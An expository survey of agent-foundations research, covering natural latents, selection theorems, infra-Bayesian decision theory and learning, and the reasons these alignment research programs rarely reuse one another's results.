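Selection theorems and natural abstractions share a motivation more than results. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth remarks that human goals seem to be about latent variables in people's models of the world. Work on natural abstractions would identify which latent variables to expect, and a selection theorem would explain why an agent has them. In his AXRP interview, he gave examples of agency from E. coli to financial markets, so he wanted both programs to apply well beyond people and computers.

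*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* invokes the Minimal Map Theorem, which says that the smallest summary of X that keeps everything relevant to S is the posterior. Statisticians have long known essentially the same fact, with the posterior as an example of a minimal sufficient statistic. Wentworth then proves his conclusion directly, so the proof doesn't depend on the Minimal Map Theorem. Work on natural abstractions also starts from the idea of keeping only the information that matters elsewhere, but Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents cites no selection theorem. Some of the forum posts on natural abstractions link to the regulator post or the selection theorems proposal, but the theorems in the 2025 paper don't rely on either.

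The two theories can easily be combined, though. Suppose X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent Λ. A regulator sees X₁, stores a summary of it, and later plays a sufficiently varied set of games about X₂. The repaired theorem implies that the regulator's minimal memory corresponds to the posterior P(X₂ | X₁). This posterior depends only on Λ, because X₁ determines Λ and gives no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. Different values of Λ give different posteriors, because X₂ also determines Λ. The memory therefore corresponds one-to-one with the natural latent. For example, someone who sees a deck before a thorough shuffle and will bet on its order afterwards needs to remember only whether it is a poker or a pinochle deck.

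This short argument depends on both the repaired theorem and the definition of a natural latent, a kind of dependence that the published work lacks. It covers only the exact case. An approximate version would need an error bound for nearly optimal regulators, which Wentworth's theorem doesn't provide.

In a related result, Nayebi proves that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, their memories are the same up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell also prove agreement between two agents, but they assume that the agents make the same predictions about the same data. Nayebi derives agreement from performance, without natural latents, and only on distinctions that the tests reward.

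## Infra-Bayesianism and those who have used it

Infra-Bayesianism studies what an agent can guarantee when its world is too complex for it to know, whereas the theorems on world models describe what an agent must know to perform well. Researchers in the program built on one another's definitions from 2020 to October 2026. Most people outside the program have borrowed only the general idea, but one group has built working software from the definitions.

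### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian's mistake about one part of the world can spoil its beliefs about another. Kosoy illustrated this on AXRP with an endless sequence of binary digits, in which the even-numbered digits follow a rule and the odd-numbered ones can be anything. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses about the sequence, A and B, and initially considers them equally likely.

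| | Ones among the even digits | Ones among the odd digits |
|---|---|---|
| The actual sequence | 60% | 50% |
| Hypothesis A | 60% | 90% |
| Hypothesis B | 40% | 50% |

A is right about the even digits, but its error about the odd ones is larger than B's error about the even ones. On average, each pair of digits shifts the odds towards B by 0.62 bits. After 20 pairs, the posterior odds will typically favour B by more than 5,000 to 1, and the learner will bet the wrong way on every even digit from then on.

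A third hypothesis would solve the problem here, but Kosoy argues that adding hypotheses won't always work. Any mixture of hypotheses that the learner can compute makes some prediction about the odd digits, and those digits may follow a pattern too complex for the learner to represent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the share of ones among the even digits and leave the odd digits unspecified, so no pattern in the odd digits counts against it.

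Other agents create the same difficulty. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak imagine Alice and Bob playing a known game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class without this defect, and it remains open.

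Learning theorists usually respond by assuming nothing about the world and comparing the learner with the best strategy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak object that guarantees for this comparison are hard to obtain beyond learning from labelled examples. In bandit problems, the bound on regret (the learner's shortfall against the best strategy) grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so a list 100 times as long makes the bound ten times larger.

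### The best worst case

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. An agent with such a belief calculates the expected value of each option under the least favourable distribution in the set, then chooses the option for which this figure is highest. For a payoff f and a credal set K, the figure is the lower expectation:

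E̲(f) = min E_P[f], taken over all P in K

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens, and the agent believes only that the chance of this is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the agent buys the ticket, the worst case is a chance of 0.3. If it sells the ticket, the worst case is 0.6, because it has to pay the buyer if the event happens. The table gives the worst expected gain in cents.

| Price of the ticket | Buy | Sell | Best choice |
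|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | +10 | −40 | Buy |
| 45 cents | −15 | −15 | Do neither |
| 70 cents | −40 | +10 | Sell |

A Bayesian who replaced the interval with its midpoint, 0.45, would buy at any price below 45 cents and sell at any price above it. The infra-Bayesian does neither at prices between 30 and 60 cents. The post *Imprecise Probability I* compares this gap to the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices.

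Lower expectations don't add up the way ordinary ones do. If a ticket that pays $1 when an event happens is worth 30 cents to the agent, the opposite ticket, which pays $1 when the event doesn't happen, might be worth 40 cents. Together they are worth $1 rather than 70 cents, because one of them always pays and the two worst cases can't both occur.

A learner can have many hypotheses, each a credal set with its own prior probability. If one of the sets contains the true environment, the learner can aim for at least the payoff that set guarantees. The size of this guarantee depends on how narrow the set is. For example, if a lottery ticket's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, its guaranteed value is zero and the learner won't buy it at any price.

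### Why updating needs an extra term

The first requirement Diffractor and Vanessa listed for their theory was a sensible way to update a set of distributions while keeping an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, doesn't do this.

An urn like the one in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper on ambiguity can show why. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $1. If it isn't, the agent learns this and has to guess whether it is red or black, winning $1 if correct.

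Before the draw, the best plan is to guess black. The agent then gets the dollar if the ball is black or yellow, and the chance of that is exactly 2/3. Guessing red guarantees only a 1/3 chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

Now suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately. If the urn contains no black balls, the ball is certainly red, and if it contains 60, the chance of red is 1/3. So guessing red guarantees at least a 1/3 chance of being right, while guessing black guarantees nothing. The agent switches to red and abandons the better plan, even though that plan already covered the case where the ball isn't yellow.

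Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by recording what the agent would have received in the cases that the observation has ruled out. In place of a probability distribution it uses an affine measure, or a-measure, which is a pair (λμ, b) made up of a distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant b. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a payoff f as λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event L, the pair changes as follows:

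(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f))

The first part keeps only the probability that μ assigned to the observed event. The second part adds to the constant whatever the agent expected to receive if the event didn't happen. In the urn example, this amount is the probability of a yellow ball times one dollar.

| Yellow balls | Constant after the update | Total for guessing red | Total for guessing black |
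|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent now keeps to its plan and guesses black. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the constant would be zero in every row, and guessing red would have been the better plan from the start. The correct update therefore depends on payoffs in situations that did not arise, which a set of ordinary distributions cannot record.

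An infradistribution is, roughly, a closed, convex set of these pairs, rescaled so that a payoff that is always 0 has value 0 and a payoff that is always 1 has value 1. Two sets that give the same lower expectation to every payoff count as the same infradistribution. A credal set, which the program calls a crisp infradistribution, is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy acknowledged that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already published an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, stated in terms of preferences among policies. Kosoy and Appel contributed the version with sets of a-measures and connected it to reinforcement learning.

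### From infradistributions to physicalism

The next steps in the program use the 2020 definition of an infradistribution directly. They describe an environment that contains a predictor by assigning an infradistribution over possible histories to each policy the agent might follow. Because the assignment depends on the whole policy, the predictor can respond to what the agent would do in situations that never occur.

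Practical learning algorithms need a simpler kind of hypothesis, in which the environment responds only to actions. Appel's *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* (April 2021) compares several forms a hypothesis can take, including some written from the agent's point of view and some from outside. One way to convert a problem with a predictor to the simpler kind is to build a guess about the agent's policy into each possible environment. If the agent does something other than what was guessed, it receives a very large reward, called Nirvana. An agent that cares about the worst case can then ignore environments in which the guess is wrong.

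The conversion doesn't always work. Suppose a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will rescue them only if the driver predicts they will pay afterwards. The prediction is right 99 percent of the time. Surviving and paying is worth 0.4, surviving without paying 0.5, and dying 0. The expected value is then 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 for paying and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for refusing.

In one converted environment, the prediction is that the person will refuse to pay. A person who would pay is rescued there only 1 percent of the time, and only then can they contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana. If Nirvana is worth 100, that environment is worth 1 to the payer, and the payer's worst case is still 0.396. If Nirvana is worth only 1, the payer's worst case drops to 0.01, barely above the value of refusing. Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the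 agent will leave a second box alone, converts well because the agent can always act against a wrong prediction.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021, removes the fixed division between agent and environment. An ordinary learning agent's hypotheses are about its own inputs, so the laws of physics alone aren't a complete hypothesis. The agent also needs extremely complicated bridge rules to translate particles and fields into, say, the pixels of its camera.

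Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an agent's camera. An agent that describes the world in pixels needs only a few extra words to suppose that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, so a preference for simple hypotheses hardly counts against the idea. A physicist would find it absurd, because nothing in the fundamental description of the world singles out that camera.

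A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places in the hypothetical world where this code is running, and should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. Physicalism depends on the earlier theory of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy says that the starting point was an infra-Bayesian agent with access to a computer it can experiment on, which gives the agent a way to handle uncertainty about the results of computations.

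Kosoy and Garrabrant both use the word "Cartesian" for a division between agent and environment. Each of Garrabrant's frames contains such a division, and the same world can have many frames, whereas Kosoy's physicalist hypotheses start without one and locate the agent by its program. The two constructions address the same subject, but neither depends on the other. When Kosoy discussed earlier attempts at the problem on AXRP, her example was *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, not Cartesian frames.

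Other people have continued this line of work. LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism page lists a 2024 post interpreting quantum mechanics in terms of physicalism, and a 2025 post by Marcus Ogren on a non-monotonic version of the theory.

### Regret bounds and a fast learner

A separate chain of results leads from Kosoy's 2024 thesis to the newest work. The thesis defines a game now called a robust bandit. An adversary chooses the true hypothesis, which assigns a credal set to each of the learner's options, or arms. In each round, the learner picks an arm and the adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set. The learner then observes an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward. Regret is the difference between the learner's total reward and the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis, but not the adversary's choices, could have guaranteed.

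Appel and Kosoy extended the game in 2025 to decisions with several steps. In one of their examples, a hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation. For that action, it gives only a lower bound on the average of the reward plus some function of the next situation, and it predicts nothing about other actions. Such a hypothesis leaves out most of the world but may still be enough to guarantee a good result.

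Neither paper shows that a computer could do the learning in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak proved in 2026 that one could in a special case where arms and outcomes are points in balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the average outcome to the arm.

For example, suppose each arm is a number x between −1 and 1, each outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₁ + y₂. The true hypothesis fixes the average of y₁ at 0.6x but doesn't specify y₂. If the learner picks x = 1, y₁ averages 0.6. The average outcome has to lie in the disc, so y₂ can't average less than −0.8, and the average reward is at least −0.2. The arm x = 0 guarantees only −1. The learner has to discover that x = 1 has the better guarantee without ever learning how the adversary chooses y₂.

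The proof uses a condition from Kosoy's earlier work called transversality, which requires the line of permitted outcomes to cut through the disc at a definite angle rather than graze its edge. In the example, estimating the average of y₁ as 0.58 instead of 0.6 changes the guaranteed reward by about 0.03. If the true average were 1, the line would touch the disc at a single point, and an error of the same size would change the guarantee by about 0.22.

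Kosoy and Pathak begin with a learner that plays one arm for a long block of rounds, averages the outcomes, and checks whether the average falls inside an ellipsoid representing what it has learned so far. If it doesn't, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid. Each enlargement more than doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so this can happen in only a few blocks. The learner may lose reward throughout those blocks, but in any other full block it does nearly as well as the best guarantee.

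Over T rounds, the regret of this learner grows roughly as T^(2/3). A better learner checks the running average after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence against its current beliefs is strong enough, which reduces the regret to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, that is a regret of 1,000 instead of 10,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes.

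Small changes make the problem much harder. If the outcomes form a simplex, which for three possibilities is a triangle, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The same is true if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, or if the equations take a slightly more complicated form. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

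By the removal test, the 2026 paper depends on Kosoy's definition of the game and on the transversality condition, because its main theorem could not be stated without them. It proves its regret bounds separately, but one side result relies on an earlier theorem. When the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, the problem reduces to one with finitely many arms, which Kosoy's thesis had shown how to turn into an ordinary adversarial bandit problem. A fast algorithm for that problem already existed.

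None of this requires a-measures. Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps an ellipsoid instead of an updated infradistribution, and its hypotheses are plain credal sets. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets in the 1970s, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) also uses only credal sets, to keep the mathematics simple. A-measures, the program's most distinctive definition, support its work on updating, predictors and physicalism, while the regret bounds rely on credal sets, an older concept that Kosoy applied to a new kind of learning problem.

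### Contacts with the other four programs

Kosoy's funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main areas of research. The first is how learning algorithms exploit the fact that regularities in the world are built from simpler ones. The second is agents that reason about their own thinking, and the third is situations with several agents, where infra-Bayesianism is meant to avoid the grain of truth problem. The first area overlaps in subject with natural abstractions, and the second with what goes on inside an agent, but the proposal doesn't mention natural abstractions, selection theorems or boundaries.

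The 2026 paper with Pathak doesn't cite any central text from the other four programs either. It does cite a 2019 paper by Critch on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, as an example of one agent predicting another. This is a courtesy reference, and Critch wrote that paper before he wrote about boundaries.

Wentworth offered a $500 prize in March 2023 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and announced the result that May. However, Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems on natural latents don't use infradistributions. They assume that two agents make exactly the same probabilistic predictions, and it isn't obvious what should replace this assumption if the agents have sets of distributions rather than single ones.

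### Dalrymple's safety plan

David Dalrymple's (davidad's) work involves both infra-Bayesianism and boundaries. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation of his ideas by other writers, appears on LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism page and on the boundaries page that Lakin built.

Dalrymple had outlined the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI systems would first build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world. People would then specify which outcomes must not happen, and an AI system would have to show that its proposed actions avoid them in the model.

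Infra-Bayesianism lets the model include a range of probabilities where scientists can't agree on one, and the safety check must then hold for the whole range. For example, if a valve fails between 1 and 3 times in 10,000, the check must use 3. Boundaries help state what must not happen. Dalrymple hoped that something like respect for the boundaries of living things would be precise enough to check, and strong enough to rule out catastrophe without a full description of human values.

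Dalrymple uses a concept from infra-Bayesianism and another from the theory of boundaries, but no theorem from either. His outline would work just as well with "using credal sets" in place of "infra-Bayesian". If the theory of boundaries failed, he would need another way to write the safety conditions, but the rest of the design could remain.

The two ideas have since developed differently. ARIA, the British research agency behind Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme, helped fund the 2025 regret bounds and the 2026 work on fast learners. In July 2026 Dalrymple published a short introduction to imprecise beliefs, which Kosoy and Pathak cite for examples where single probabilities aren't enough. Boundaries, by contrast, still lacked agreed definitions at the 2024 workshop.

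### Universal AI with missing probabilities

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learner, leads to imprecise beliefs in a different way. It predicts using a mixture of programs, some of which stop producing output. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two readings of a hypothesis whose probabilities sum to less than one. Suppose a hypothesis gives the next symbol a probability of 0.5 of being 1 and 0.3 of being 0, leaving 0.2 unassigned. On the first reading, there is a 20 percent chance that the agent's history ends, which some researchers have called a chance of death. On the second, the remaining 0.2 could be divided between the two symbols in any way, so the probability of a 1 lies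 anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The second reading turns each hypothesis into a credal set.

If a 1 is worth 1 and a 0 is worth nothing, the cautious value on the second reading is 0.5. The first reading also gives 0.5 if death is worth nothing, but it gives 0.6 if the designer values death at 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter calculate values for the second reading with the Choquet integral, a standard tool for non-additive probabilities. They prove that this method reproduces AIXI's usual value function as a special case and is slightly easier to compute than the general version of the first reading.

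Their mathematics comes from the older literature on imprecise probability. They cite Appel and Kosoy's paper as a courtesy, in a survey of related work, as a recent application to reinforcement learning. Wyeth explains in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025) that the project began with a small technical difference between two definitions of AIXI's value function. Kosoy likewise told AXRP that she had read little about imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak in turn cite a 2025 paper by Wyeth, Hutter and others for progress on the grain of truth problem.

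Some writers elsewhere have borrowed only the vocabulary of infra-Bayesianism. LocalCharts' *Compositional imprecise probability* calls a set of probability distributions an "infraprior" and describes the approach as imprecise or infra-Bayesian. The older term, "credal set", would work equally well for its example, a belief in 1903 about whether heavier-than-air flight is possible.

### An agent built from the definitions

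The paper by Aryal and colleagues is the clearest example of work outside the founders' own that depends on infra-Bayesianism. Its 15 contributors, working through the mentoring programme SPAR, built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent stores an infradistribution as a finite list of a-measures and updates it with the rule that preserves consistency. It keeps the list short by using a result from Appel's 2020 work that only the minimal points of the set affect any lower expectation. The agent as built requires this result as well as the infra-Bayesian definitions and update rule.

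The experiments vary in how much of the full theory they need. In one, the first arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change every round. The agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 probability of a payoff. The calculation needs only credal sets, and Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pick the same arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also keeps choosing the second arm even if the first pays more for a long time, since an adversary might be luring it.

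In a version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor may put $10 in one box, and the other box always holds $1. Taking only the predictor's box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent switches to taking only that box at this threshold. The agent knows the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so it succeeds because it evaluates whole policies, not because it considers a worst case.

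The most informative experiment has two arms, one giving a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In risky worlds, the 70 percent arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents assign either 99 or 1 percent.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
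|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in dangerous worlds and far better in safe ones. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up almost all the available gain to avoid a trap that usually isn't there. It outperforms the Bayesian agent only if the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong.

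The software handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and a situation that doesn't change from step to step. Aryal and colleagues also report that its regret grows in proportion to time, whereas the regret in Kosoy and Pathak's special case grows only with about the square root of time. Aryal and colleagues' software runs the 2020 update rule but has no strong guarantee about learning. Kosoy and Pathak prove a strong guarantee, but for a learner that doesn't use the rule.

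## Why the programs seldom build on one another, and whether it matters

Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why these five programs in particular share so few results. But researchers have said how they choose problems, why they put off reading each other's work and why they distrust some of it. The record supports some of these explanations better than others.

### Questions kept apart on purpose

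In a 2022 interview with Filan about physicalism, Kosoy said she makes the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something non-trivial to prove, then removes them one at a time. Because each problem gets its own assumptions, the lines of research are separate, and she expects them to merge only near the end, ideally into "a grand, big theory".

If other researchers work this way too, they will probably use few of one another's results in the early years, because a theorem proved under one set of assumptions is seldom usable under another. Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem, for example, doesn't cover agents with infra-Bayesian beliefs.

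This explanation is weaker where two programs study nearly the same question. Critch and Garrabrant did so, but they did not prove a theorem connecting their answers.

Kosoy's interview with Filan points to another missed connection between the programs. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing about a probability. Kosoy pointed out that agents who describe the world from their own vantage points don't really share a prior, and conjectured that physicalist agents, who describe it from outside, would satisfy a theorem like Aumann's. She also thought that facts about which programs are running, and what they output, could give two such agents a common subject. Natural latents address much the same difficulty, but Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper doesn't mention her conjecture. When Filan asked whose work fitted well with hers, Kosoy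 said she wasn't "super aware" of any, then mentioned a post by Demski that she had read a few days earlier.

### The price of someone else's mathematics

Filan also told Kosoy that many people put off reading the infra-Bayesian posts because they look "a bit mathy" and the benefit is unclear. Wentworth's $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory suggests that the theory takes real effort to learn, even for a researcher in a neighbouring program. The effort isn't prohibitive, though, since Aryal and 14 others learned enough of the theory to build a working agent.

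Researchers also leave easy results unused. Eisenstat, for example, could have used the central theorem about natural latents but proved the step he needed himself. When a proof is as short as that one, finding it again may take less time than reading someone else's paper and checking that the definitions match. Very easy theorems, like very hard ones, therefore tend not to be used outside the program that produced them.

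### Theorems that change under the same title

In April 2025, the organisers of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical alignment research, published an account of its first proceedings. They reported that some academics accuse alignment researchers of redoing existing work and neglecting earlier literature, and they saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms. Forum comments arrive quickly, but a good journal requires authors to compare their work with existing research. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a newer project, also complain that forums lack depth, filtering and "legible certification".

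The history of natural latents shows one risk of building on another program's results. The version of *Natural Latents* dated 17 March 2025 examines when one agent's latents can be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. The September version instead examines when one agent's latents are a function of the other's, and it uses a stricter definition of redundancy. Anyone who had built on the March theorem would have had to check whether their own result still held, because the proof meant to connect the two definitions failed.

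However, a stable statement isn't enough to attract users. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem has been available as a paper since 2021. It has two published proofs and a formalisation by Kumar, but none of the formal papers from the other programs uses it. Other writers have used Critch's definition of a boundary, even though it exists only as a forum post.

### Two outside reviews of natural abstractions

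A researcher who can't check a theorem has good reason not to build on it. In 2023, two outside reviews examined Wentworth's theory closely enough to tell whether this applied to it. Jenner, Lang and Chan divided the theory into nine claims, confirmed their understanding with Wentworth, and wrote out full proofs of two of his theorems. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had hoped for a similar theory, questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours and concluded that the technical ideas were "oversold and underwhelming".

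Both reviews objected that the theorems described infinite systems. Wentworth's telephone theorem, for instance, concerns information passed along a chain of variables. The information later variables carry about the first cannot increase, so it approaches a limit, and far enough along the chain, whatever remains passes from one variable to the next almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't specify how far that is. If a single bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, none of the information survives in the limit, but 0.99 bits remain after a thousand steps. Jenner, Lang and Chan gave the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy.

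Soares focused on a different theorem, in which Wentworth defined redundant information by resampling. Resampling means picking a variable at random, redrawing it from its distribution given all the others, and repeating this indefinitely. Information that survives must be stored in more than one variable.

The problem appears when a coin of unknown bias is flipped only finitely many times. With infinitely many flips, redrawing one of them doesn't change the overall frequency of heads, so the information about the bias survives. With 1,000 flips, each redraw can shift the frequency slightly, and after a few million redraws hardly any trace of the original frequency remains. By this definition, 1,000 flips contain no redundant information about the bias, even though they determine it to within a few percentage points. Soares objected that "There are only finitely many windows!" because he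 wanted a theory that could explain concepts such as windows.

Wentworth agreed with Jenner, Lang and Chan that he needed finite versions, and later said they were harder to find than he had expected. The 2025 paper *Natural Latents* provides them, with theorems that apply to as few as two observables and include error bounds.

Jenner, Lang and Chan also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides a system into variables. Their example was a pair of particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. To apply it to the 2025 definition, suppose both positions are centered on −10 or both on +10, with equal probability, and each varies independently around that center, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Either position reveals the side, and the positions are independent given the side, so the side is almost exactly a natural latent. The same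 particles can also be described by their average position and the second position minus the first. These two quantities are independent, so they have only a trivial natural latent.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some variables, and that it makes no sense to mix the states of distant regions. One reviewer answered that physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide up the data.

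Another objection was that information theory ignores how hard a translation is to compute. If Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of Alice's, each may determine the other even though nobody could decrypt Bob's in practice. Wentworth accepted the objection and said he was working on it, but the 2025 paper doesn't address it.

Soares's deepest objection was that one theorem assumes small summaries exist without explaining why they do. The theorem is roughly that if a small summary captures all the information a large body of data contains about some parameter, then most of the data follow a convenient family of distributions. Wentworth agreed that the missing explanation was "a great big gap in the current theorems". He had also hoped to derive a result about abstractions from this theorem, but he told Jenner, Lang and Chan that his proof had failed and that the result was probably false.

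Wentworth and Lorell leave that theorem out of the 2025 paper and only partly answer Soares's question. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for an exact natural latent to exist, but for approximate ones they rely mainly on examples. They also do not show that natural latents are small. For example, the natural latent for two identical copies of a novel is the entire text.

The paper's error bounds cover imperfect latents but not small disagreements between the agents' predictions. Neither review could have discussed this gap, which Wentworth and Lorell's side acknowledged in the forum discussion. For example, Bob might be certain that two screens will stay blank, while Alice sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that both will show the same random string of a million bits. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Alice's natural latent is whatever the screens show, and Bob's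 can be a constant. Bob's latent then leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, as measured by her probabilities.

### Whether distrust explains the record

Soares was also troubled by the gap between Wentworth's theorems and his descriptions of them. He charitably proposed that Wentworth might have meant the mathematics only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected this reading.

One of Soares's examples is also relevant to selection theorems. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market may refuse a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, then offers the same deal with the roles reversed. If each deal needs the consent of both, they refuse both deals and each miss a gain of $2. Soares replied that capable traders would accept both deals and even out the gains between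 themselves, or agree to accept both before they knew whom each deal would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. His argument is closely related to his work on agents that act for several utility functions at once, so anyone who had built on that work would have needed to know of Soares's objection.

Wentworth replied to the complaint about rigour by saying that formal detail is worth adding only once the definitions are right, and that academic incentives push researchers to make their work easier to defend than is best for finding the truth. One reviewer answered that more precision would help him find true results faster. Two of Wentworth's theorems had been public for about 18 months before anyone published full proofs.

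Distrust probably did discourage some people from using the early theory. But Lang, who had helped write those proofs, later co-wrote *Factored Space Models* without using any of the results, so difficulty in checking them can't have been the obstacle in his case. Gillen and Chiang published their translations six months after the 2025 paper, which suggests that clear proofs helped, though the two also had to wait for Eisenstat's paper on condensation, which also appeared in 2025. Distrust of Wentworth's work can't explain why the other programs don't use Garrabrant's theorem.

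### Who has time to connect the programs

Jenner, Lang and Chan accepted that one researcher can propose ideas and leave others to formalise, test and explain them, but only if enough people do that work. *An Alignment Journal*, the first announcement of the Alignment Journal, also attributes gaps in peer review partly to a lack of suitable reviewers. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstractions, which gives an idea of the shortage.

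Whether researchers build on one another's work depends partly on who has time to learn a second theory. Several of the works that formalised, connected or extended other people's results came at least partly from training programmes or residencies. The small number of researchers doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since a small group should find it easier to keep up with each other's work.

| Work | Programme |
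|---|---|
| Lang's part in the 2023 proofs about natural abstractions | SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars |
| Gillen and Chiang's translations | PIBBSS and Iliad residency |
| The division of the excess condensation score into two parts | Iliad fellowship |
| Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent | SPAR |
| Cifuentes's extension of the 2025 theorem on world models | Dovetail fellowship |

Cifuentes presented the extension in January 2026 in a series of talks by Dovetail fellows. Some of this pattern would appear anyway, because training programs bring many people into the field. But the founders of a research program usually spend their time extending their own theory, while a fellow can spend several months learning someone else's. Of the explanations researchers have offered, a shortage of people with time to learn another program's theory best fits the record.

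### Residencies, conferences and a journal

The residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad produced the clearest result, Gillen and Chiang's translations. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel said Iliad planned to start three more fellowship cohorts before the end of 2026.

Two conferences have brought the programs together, but no published theorem linking two programs appears to have come out of either. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* announced a five-day meeting of 30 to 40 people in March 2025, and its topics included natural abstractions, "abstraction boundaries" and infra-Bayesian learning theory. *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* described Iliad's plan for a meeting of about 35 people in March 2026.

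The first ILIAD conference, in 2024, had about 120 participants, and its proceedings appeared in 2025 with nine workshop papers. The organisers admitted that taking more than eight months to publish them was "silly". They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the next issue, they planned to publish submissions during review and pay about $200 for a useful review. Iliad held a second conference, ODYSSEY, with more than 100 people in August 2025 and announced a third, with 150 to 200, for August 2026.

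The first proceedings gave Wentworth and Lorell a reason to write up natural latents as a paper. They later replaced it, and the replacement is the version others can now check.

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experience. It covers agent foundations, and Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. Each article will have a permanent version of record and a guide, written by reviewers, to what it contributes and whom it might help. The editors welcome counterexamples and failed formalisations, and will accept work that translates or combines existing results, so a paper like Gillen and Chiang's would be eligible. When they announced the editorial board in 2026, they were just beginning to invite submissions and planned to open the journal to everyone that October, so it's too early to look for an effect on reuse. The journal could provide stable statements and checked proofs, but the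 other programs didn't use Garrabrant's theorem, which already had both.

### Is it a fault?

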